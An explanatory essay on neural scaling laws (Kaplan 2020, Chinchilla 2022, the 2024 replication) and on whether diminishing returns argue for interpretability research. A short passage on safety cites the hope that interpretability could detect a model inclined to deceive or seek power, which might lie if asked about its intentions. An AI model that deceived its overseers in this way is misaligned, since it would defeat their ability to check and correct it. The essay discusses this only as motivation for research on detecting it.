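# Diminishing returns in neural scaling laws, and whether they give a reason to do interpretability research

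## The argument and the terms it uses

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a neural network's prediction error to the resources used to train it. For a language model, those resources are the size of the network (its number of parameters), the amount of text and the number of arithmetic operations. The error falls smoothly as the resources grow, but each equal increase lowers it by less than the one before. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential set of these laws in 2020. By 2022 the largest language models had more than 500 billion parameters, because developers expected larger models to perform better.

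Some people argue that if further scaling improves neural networks less and less, the field should work on understanding what happens inside them, which is called interpretability research. The argument takes several steps from the flattening curve to that conclusion, and most of them depend on terms with exact meanings.

### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that reported the 2020 laws, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model is a neural network that computes these probabilities from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that actually came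 next in a text, then changes the parameters slightly so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

This stage is called pretraining, and later stages adjust the model further. One of them is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge.

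In pretraining, a model's score is its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives each true token. For Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", a model might give "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". These probabilities are invented for illustration. Their negative logarithms are 2.30, 1.61 and 3.00, so the loss is 2.30. If the model had given "chocolate" 0.10, the loss would have been 2.07. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

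The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and it is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is e^2.30, or about 10, so the model did as well as one that divided its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, at every step.

Researchers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this. The loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so losses on different test sets are not comparable. Researchers still use this measure. Raschka discusses an OpenAI chart from November 2026 that compares the company's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, by log-perplexity. He points out that it measures prediction, not success at tasks, which matters later in the argument.

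### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three letters recur in the literature. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the training compute, meaning the total count of arithmetic operations. For a standard language model they obey a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the six by counting operations per token. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The estimate leaves out some smaller sets of operations, such as those for the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked it against an itemised count for six models of between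 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than 10 percent.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute, C, is therefore about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need almost 19 years to complete them. An earlier model, Gopher, used nearly the same compute, with four times the parameters but only 300 billion tokens. The same amount of compute can therefore train very different models. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

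### A power law with a floor

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Scaling laws for the loss usually add a constant:

L = E + k/X^a

L is the loss, and X is whichever resource the experimenter varies while the others are plentiful. The constant E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large X gets. The rest, k/X^a, is the reducible loss. The exponent a sets how fast it falls as X grows, and the coefficient k sets its scale. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) introduced these names for the two parts and fitted the formula to models of images, video and mathematics.

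Take a made-up case with E = 1.7, k = 1.6 and a = 0.301, an exponent that makes every tenfold increase in X halve the reducible loss. (Fitted exponents for language models run from about 0.05 to 0.34, depending on the resource and on whether the fit includes a floor.)

| Resource X | Reducible loss | Total loss L | Fall in L since the row above | log₁₀ of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | – | 0.20 |
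| 10 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | −0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | −1.00 |

On ordinary axes, this curve drops steeply and then runs almost flat. By X = 1,000, a tenth of the way along the horizontal axis, the loss has fallen by 1.4, out of a total fall of 1.5. The first tenfold increase in X adds 9 units and lowers the loss by 0.8, while the last adds 9,000 units and lowers it by 0.1.

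On logarithmic axes, every tenfold increase has the same width and every halving has the same height. Taking logarithms of the reducible loss gives log(L − E) = log k − a log X, which is a straight line with slope −a, and the last column of the table drops by 0.30 from each row to the next. Halving k would lower the whole line without changing its slope, which in this example would have the same effect on the reducible loss as a tenfold increase in X. Doubling a would make the line twice as steep, so each tenfold increase in X would cut the reducible loss to a quarter.

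On logarithmic axes, the loss minus the floor E forms a straight line, but the total loss bends as it nears E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws with no floor and saw no bend over the range they could test, though they noted that the trend had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

The loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that "I really like" continues half the time with "chocolate" and half the time with "coffee". The best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5, and its average loss on that token is 0.69. A worse model that gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other has an average loss of 1.20. The 0.69 is the entropy of the text. The extra 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and only this part can shrink with training. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of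 natural language* (2026) makes the same split and treats the entropy as a property of the text alone. But the entropy also depends on how much of the preceding text one takes into account, since more context can lower it and never raises it.

Nobody observes E directly. It comes out of the fit, as the value toward which the curve seems to be heading, and to equate it with the entropy of text one has to assume, as Henighan and colleagues say openly, that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would model the text perfectly. In 2020 they could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a value of 1.69 nats per token for their own data, using a formula that handles both resources at once:

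L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The A term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training, and the B term is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. Adding parameters without more data shrinks only the A term, so the loss levels off at E plus the B term.

### What interpretability researchers do

A trained network is a very large collection of numbers that no human wrote, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers compute. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a good short account of their work. Researchers first looked at single neurons, the network's basic units, and found that a few stood for recognisable things while most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons,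 so the concepts share neurons. A method called the sparse autoencoder finds combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts, called features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion. Researchers can turn a feature up or down and watch how the model's behaviour changes. They also trace circuits, the chains by which one feature activates another. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin.

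### The argument in five premises

With the terms in place, the case for moving from scaling to interpretability looks like this:

1. The loss falls by a power law in data and parameters.
2. Returns to data and parameters therefore diminish.
3. The diminishing is a real limit on what matters.
4. Progress therefore needs something other than more data and parameters.
5. Interpretability can supply it.

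Premise 1 rests on measurement, and premise 2 is close to arithmetic. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports, based on OpenAI's curves, that halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much compute, and objects that logarithmic axes make this look like steady progress. "Diminishing" has more than one sense, and the blog post *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* would reserve "diminishing returns" for results worse than the power law predicts. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, considers diminishing returns compatible with progress that is predictable and still worth paying for.

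Premise 3 is about abilities, costs or how far the method can ultimately go, rather than about the loss. Some eminent researchers support it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, as denying that scaling language models alone will lead to human-level AI, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever as declaring a return to "the age of research". But the same article reports that scaling continues to work and that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop.

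People accept premise 4 for different reasons. *Achieving AGI Intelligently*, an essay calling for "not more scale, but more structure", accepts that scaling would lead to general intelligence if energy and data were unlimited, but argues for structure because both are limited. Forethought suggests that other approaches may scale far more efficiently, since humans learn without reading the whole internet. But premise 4 doesn't specify which approach to pursue. The researchers in Transformer's article favor models that learn how the physical world behaves, learning by trial and error without human text, and hybrids of language models with symbolic reasoning. Someone could accept the first four premises and fund any of these, so the argument for interpretability needs another premise.

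The company Goodfire, which sells interpretability as a way of building AI, comes close to asserting the whole argument. It calls today's scaling approach "fundamentally limited" because developers cannot understand, debug or shape what their models learn, and it promises to build the next generation "not by scaling alone, but by understanding". Advocates differ, though, on what they expect understanding to deliver, and premise 5 has at least three readings.

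In one version of the argument, interpretability explains the scaling curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a scaling law can summarise how networks behave without giving a full causal mechanism. The missing mechanism might lie in how networks store and process features. Liu, at MIT, pursues this idea in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* by deriving the exponents from properties of the network, including superposition. Liu makes the comparison that the Egyptians could have built ever larger pyramids without getting to the moon, whereas understanding gravity made rockets possible. This work would succeed if it produced a theory that predicts the measured exponents, and perhaps when they will change. Whether it counts as interpretability is partly a question of labels. *What's the difference*, a post about the "physics of AI", treats that field as separate from interpretability.

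Interpretability might also lead to better models, even if no one explains the scaling curve. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers understand training only at the level of scaling curves and otherwise guess, train and check. In its example, a model trained on arithmetic written in a pirate's voice gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate. If researchers can see which features each piece of text would strengthen, they can train the model to do the arithmetic without picking up the voice. Goodfire expects this kind of training to give much better returns to scale. This can be tested by checking whether a model developed with interpretability tools outperforms one developed at the same cost without them.

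The remaining reading concerns safety. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, even in a model that seems to behave well. Asking such a model about its intentions is of little use because it might lie. A scan could be useful by finding faults that other tests miss, even if it did not lower the loss at all. Amodei says the work is urgent because AI is improving so quickly that interpretability may not be ready in time.

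## What the measured scaling laws say

Power laws in machine learning are older than large language models. Kaplan and colleagues cite two papers from 2001 that found power laws relating performance to dataset size. They count *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues, among the work closest to their own. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits that study with early evidence that predictable scaling holds across tasks and kinds of data.

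A developer who can afford a bigger training run has to decide how much of the extra compute to use for a larger network and how much for more text. Hestness and colleagues found that the data should grow faster than the network. Kaplan and colleagues found that it should grow more slowly, and two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate.

### The 2020 measurements

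Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their networks ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. To isolate the effect of size, they trained networks of many sizes on the full dataset until further training hardly helped. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one 36-layer design on subsets of the text and stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the network size that gave the lowest loss at each budget. The results fitted three power laws without a floor:

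L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Compute is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula for L(N) gives a loss of 2.30 for a network of 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one twice as large, a drop of 5 percent. Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 percent, and doubling the compute lowers it by about 3 percent. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

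Apart from size, little about the network affected the loss. A design with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The loss was higher on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the networks grew and the loss fell.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best network size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this seems to contradict the exponents, since data has the larger one and should therefore help more. But those exponents describe networks trained for as long as training helped. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate formula to the loss during training, in which the exponent for training steps was 0.76, ten times the exponent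 for parameters. A few more steps therefore remove most of the loss that comes from stopping early, and the rest of the compute can go into a larger network. They estimated that the most efficient run stops when the loss is about 10 percent above the level the network would eventually reach.

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their equations could not all hold at large enough scales. Their recommended dataset grows so slowly with compute that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two curves cross at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. The researchers considered this point many orders of magnitude away, but 10,000 petaflop-days is about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, and by 2022 developers had trained Gopher and Chinchilla with around 6 × 10²³ each.

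### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data.

In one method, the researchers trained networks of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, then used the training curves to find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained networks of many sizes on each, so larger networks trained on fewer tokens. Within each budget, loss rose toward both extremes of size, because the smallest networks had too few parameters and the largest trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses for each budget to find the network size with the lowest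 loss. In the remaining method, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

| Estimate | Best N grows as | Best D grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Loss formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| The 2020 study | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With exponents of one half, ten times the compute should buy about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

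The formula is the one from the previous section:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The A term comes from the limited size of the network and the B term from the limited amount of training text. Because the formula adds these terms, extra text lowers the predicted loss by the same amount whatever the size of the network. Later work has questioned this simplifying assumption.

### Deriving the compute-optimal split

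With a fixed budget and C = 6ND, choosing the number of parameters also fixes the number of tokens, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

Raising N shrinks the A term, but it leaves fewer tokens and so enlarges the B term. At the lowest loss, the slope is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

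αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls for a 1 percent increase in parameters, and the right side does the same for tokens. Either increase takes 1 percent more compute. If one lowered the loss more than the other, the developer could reduce the loss by shifting compute toward it, so the two sides must be equal at the best split.

To get N and D separately, replace D with C/(6N) again and collect the powers of N:

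N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β

Taking the root gives the compute-optimal sizes:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If β is smaller than α, the B term shrinks more slowly, so the optimal number of tokens grows faster than the number of parameters. With the optimal allocation, both reducible terms fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the reducible loss also follows a power law in compute.

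### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, which has 280 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla 70 billion. It predicted every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, better than Gopher did. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. It scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects and lower in four.

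However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla's developers also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a test at 680 million parameters, a model trained with both changes clearly beat one trained with Gopher's setup. They also modified the tokenizer and the mix of texts. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on the prediction scores than on the exams.

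A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of splitting compute between model size and training data. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under the new estimate. The researchers trained a model close to each size, using the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width for both, and the smaller model reached a lower loss.

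### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two results to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, long enough for about 130 billion tokens. They then used losses measured partway through. At 20 billion tokens, for example, the rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned for that length. This made short training look less effective than it is.

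The bias can make the best network size appear to grow too quickly with budget. At any one budget, larger networks see fewer tokens and stop earlier in the schedule, so the bias penalizes them most. It is worst at small budgets, where all the runs are short, and fades as budgets grow, so the best size is underestimated most at small budgets. Kaplan and colleagues tried several schedules and found that the choice hardly mattered at convergence, but the most efficient runs stop well before convergence.

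Another cause was how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, out of N because networks of different depths then fell on a single line. The table can hold most of a small network's parameters, but it holds only a small share of a large network's. One of their small networks, with 2 layers of width 128, had about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. A network with 48 layers of width 1,600 has 1.47 billion outside and 80 million in it. Between the two, the count without the table grows by a factor of 3,750 and the full count by a factor of about 230. A law stated in terms of the count without the table will therefore show network size growing much faster with compute, at least while the networks are small.

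Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this explanation. They simulated the Chinchilla study at small scale, left the embedding table out of the parameter count, and got an exponent close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. They conclude that the parameter counting and the small scale account for much of the disagreement, and they favor Chinchilla's estimate. If those two conditions nearly reproduce the 2020 exponent, the learning-rate schedule probably mattered less than Hoffmann and colleagues thought.

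The small scale of the 2020 study's models also matters because the curve of best model size against compute budget bends. Many of those models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the models in the 2022 study had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that fits to their smallest models gave different projections from fits to their largest, which suggests that even their own law might overestimate the best model size at very large compute budgets.

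### What the 2024 replication corrected

In the 2022 paper, Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the training curves and the fixed-compute valleys, but the published loss formula implied that about 70 would be best. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) worked out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's color. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs that had unusually high losses and very little text for their model size, then fitted the same formula to the other 240.

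"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" found two mistakes in the 2022 paper. First, the fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit. It averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger its stopping rule. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. Second, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this rounding raises the B term by 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

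The early stopping also explains the paper's implausible precision. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for the best network size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs by the replication's estimate, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
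| Replication, 240 runs | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |
| Replication, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 463.3 | 0.345 | 12,530 | 0.452 |

With the replication's corrected coefficients, the formula gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. This matches the other two methods and supports the advice that developers had taken from the paper.

### A worked example

The replication's 240-run fit gives a concrete sense of the sizes involved. For Chinchilla, the formula is

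L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(70 × 10⁹)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658

The table below works this out and does the same for Gopher and for a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A term | B term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
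| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

The floor E makes up 92 percent of Chinchilla's loss, leaving only 0.157 nats reducible. Chinchilla's A and B terms are nearly equal, as the derivation requires when α and β are nearly equal. Gopher's B term is more than twice its A term, so Gopher was trained on too little text. The formulas for the best split of Chinchilla's compute give about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose.

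The hypothetical 700-billion-parameter model, trained on ten times as much text as Chinchilla, needs a hundred times the compute and has a loss 0.088 lower. That is a reduction of 4 percent in total loss but 56 percent in reducible loss. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, a developer could reach a loss of 1.929 by putting the whole increase into parameters, 1.931 by putting it all into tokens, or 1.921 by splitting it in the best proportion. Even an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the hypothetical model's.

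These coefficients also show why the exponents of 2020 are so much smaller than those of 2022. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 describes how the total loss falls, while the 2022 exponent of about 0.35 describes how only part of it falls. If we assume unlimited data and treat the total loss as a pure power law, the replication's formula gives an exponent of 0.11 around 100 million parameters and 0.06 around a billion. The 2020 value lies between them, so the two laws describe a similar decline over the sizes that both studies covered. They diverge for much larger networks, where only the 2022 formula flattens towards a floor.

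### How far to trust the fits

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning and devotes a section to how tricky they are to fit. Both judgments are fair. Problems arise when someone extends a formula beyond the runs used to fit it.

The three fits in the coefficient table show how quickly this goes wrong. They all use the same formula and data from the same experiments.

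| Fit | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 700 billion, 14 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Replication, 240 runs | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| Replication, all 245 runs | 2.53 | 2.01 | 1.94 |

For a model well inside the measured range, the three fits agree to two decimal places. At Chinchilla's scale, which is already an extrapolation, they differ by 0.09, and at ten times that scale by 0.14. The gain from a hundredfold increase in compute ranges from 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the fit. The original fit is flawed, but the two replication fits differ only in whether they include five of the 245 runs. The subtitle of *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) links this sort of problem to the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well.

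Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other random choices. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, by the formula, is only slightly more, at 0.026. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected the losses of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. It found that predictions are generally best when they come from models of similar size to the target, but that losses vary enough between seeds that several small models are sometimes more useful than one large one.

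The choice of formula also affects extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues had used a formula in which the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the network. *Skaling* (2026) combines this coupling with Chinchilla's exponents and compares the result with the additive formula. On one large set of runs, both formulas explained at least 99.5 percent of the variation. But the coupled formula's error was about a third of the additive formula's when extrapolated to larger networks, and less than half when extrapolated to more data. At the most distant points, the two did about equally well. With a sparser selection of the same runs, the additive formula's error at those points was six times as large as the coupled formula's. A good fit to the available runs is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict larger ones accurately.

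Published studies often make these choices hard to check. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a power law, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. Their experiments showed that changing such details can alter a study's conclusions, including its estimate of the best number of tokens per parameter. The training runs also need care. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post based on experience of training models, warns against assuming that a bigger network with more compute will necessarily be better.

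The dataset changes the fitted numbers, though perhaps not the general rule that network size and training data should grow equally. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-compute experiment on another collection of web text and on computer code. The exponent for the best network size was 0.50 for the web text and 0.53 for the code, so the rule still roughly held. But Besiroglu and colleagues point to measurements by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues have since trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a dataset to measure how removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting the text change the fitted coefficients. All the laws in this section assume a supply of fresh text. Researchers who plan to reuse text add further terms, as Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) did in *Quadrillion-parameter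 transformers and how to train them*.

The advice to grow parameters and tokens together has the best support. Three methods, two further datasets and a corrected fit all support it, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust. The exact ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider any ratio from 4 to 40 consistent with their fit.

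The floor, E, is even less certain. Its value is 1.69, 1.82 and 1.89 in the three fits, a spread of 0.20 nats, which is larger than the entire reducible loss at Chinchilla's scale (0.157 by the 240-run fit). The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the 700-billion-parameter model, which is below the floor in both replication fits. These data therefore don't establish how close a model of that size would be to the floor.

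## What "diminishing returns" means for a power law

In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner wrote in *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, published on Econlib, that language models faced severe diminishing returns to more data. He doubted that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would know even twice as much after reading a hundred more. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that people in the field already knew this in detail and that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start."

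The two could agree and still draw different lessons, because people use "diminishing returns" for at least four claims:

- Falling marginal returns: each extra unit of a resource lowers the loss by less than the one before.
- Constant proportional returns: each doubling removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, and so a smaller absolute amount each time.
- A floor: the loss approaches a level that no amount of the resource can get it below.
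- A shortfall: a model does worse than its developers' scaling law forecast.

Suppose a lab's current model has a loss of 2.000, and its researchers have fitted a power law for compute with a floor of 1.800 and an exponent of 0.178. They train the next model with ten times as much compute. They expect this to multiply the reducible loss of 0.200 by 10^(−0.178), or 0.664, which would bring the total loss to 1.933, and the finished model has exactly that loss. Whether the lab has run into diminishing returns depends on what is meant by the term.

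### Falling marginal returns

For a single resource X, the formula is L = E + k·X^(−a). Its derivative gives the change in loss per extra unit:

dL/dX = −ak·X^(−a−1) = −a(L − E)/X

The derivative is negative, so more of the resource always lowers the loss. For any positive k and a, the derivative's size shrinks towards zero as X grows, so marginal returns fall from the first unit. Multiplying X by ten divides the gain from one more unit by 10^(1+a), which is 15 for the lab.

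In *Skaling*, researchers at Meta estimated these slopes from about 400 training runs on a grid, without first choosing a scaling law. The gain from one more parameter shrank roughly as N^(−1.3), and the gain from one more token shrank roughly as D^(−1.3). The formula gives these rates when its exponents are about 0.3.

Marginal returns fall faster under a power law with a larger exponent, because less loss is left to remove. Falling marginal returns therefore don't show that a method scales badly. With an exponent of 1, a tenfold increase in X removes 90 percent of the reducible loss and divides the marginal return by 100. With an exponent of 0.05, the same increase removes only 11 percent and divides the marginal return by 11.

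### Constant proportional returns

Doubling X multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−a), whatever the starting value of X. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) limits this pattern to a middle range. The curve is flat when there is so little data that a model can only make a best guess, and it flattens again when there is so much data that the loss is near its floor.

The lab's previous tenfold increase lowered its reducible loss from 0.301 to 0.200 nats, and the new one lowered it to 0.133. Each increase removed 34 percent of the remaining reducible loss, which was 0.101 nats the first time and 0.067 the second.

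Multiplying a resource by m multiplies the reducible loss by m^(−a), so halving that loss requires m = 2^(1/a). This multiplier rises very quickly as the exponent a gets small.

| Exponent a | Multiplier that halves the loss | Example | Loss it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Some older theories, for data | Reducible |
| 1/2 | 4 | Other older theories, for data | Reducible |
| 1/3 | 8 | Roughly the 2022 exponents for parameters and for data | Reducible |
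| 0.178 | 49 | Compute, from the corrected 2022 fit | Reducible |
| 1/6 | 64 | Compute, if parameters and data both have exponents of 1/3 | Reducible |
| 0.095 | About 1,500 | Data, 2020 | Whole |
| 0.076 | About 9,100 | Parameters, 2020 | Whole |
| 0.050 | About 1,050,000 | Compute, 2020 | Whole |

The theoretical values in the first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review*. Measured returns are much poorer than those theories predicted. The row for 1/6 follows from the one for 1/3, since a developer who needs eight times the parameters and eight times the tokens needs 64 times the compute.

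The last column matters because the 2020 laws of Kaplan and colleagues have no floor. Their factor of a million is therefore not comparable with the factor of 49, and the difference does not show that scaling improved 20,000-fold between the two studies. When the lab's reducible loss fell by 34 percent, its whole loss fell by only 3.4 percent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies that leave out the floor find a compute exponent of about 0.05.

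*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tests how leaving out the constant term affects a power-law fit to six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The omission changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. Pearce and Song recommend that future studies always include the constant term when they relate loss to compute.

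### A floor

Under its fitted law, the lab can lower its loss by at most another 0.133 nats, however much it spends. Falling marginal returns alone would not imply such a limit.

But the lab can learn very little from this success about where the floor is. Suppose the true floor were 1.600 and the exponent 0.089. That law would give the same loss and slope at the old model's compute, and its forecast for the new model would be 1.926 instead of 1.933. The difference of 0.007 is well within the variation of about 0.02 between random seeds. With this lower floor, however, the lab would have 0.326 nats left to gain, more than twice as much as with the original floor.

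Kaplan and colleagues guessed at the loss floor from the point where their compute and data laws cross. They conjectured that models of that scale might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case the loss there, very roughly 1.7 nats per token, would estimate the entropy of language.

They also suggested a thought experiment that shows why the distance to the floor measures progress better than the whole loss. If someone added random tokens to every test passage, no model could predict them, and every model's loss would rise by the same amount. A given improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the whole loss, although the models would predict the real text just as well. Kaplan and colleagues thought even a small decrease in the distance to such a floor might represent a large gain in quality. The LessWrong discussion *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*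 cites evidence that some results on other tasks keep improving as the loss nears its floor.

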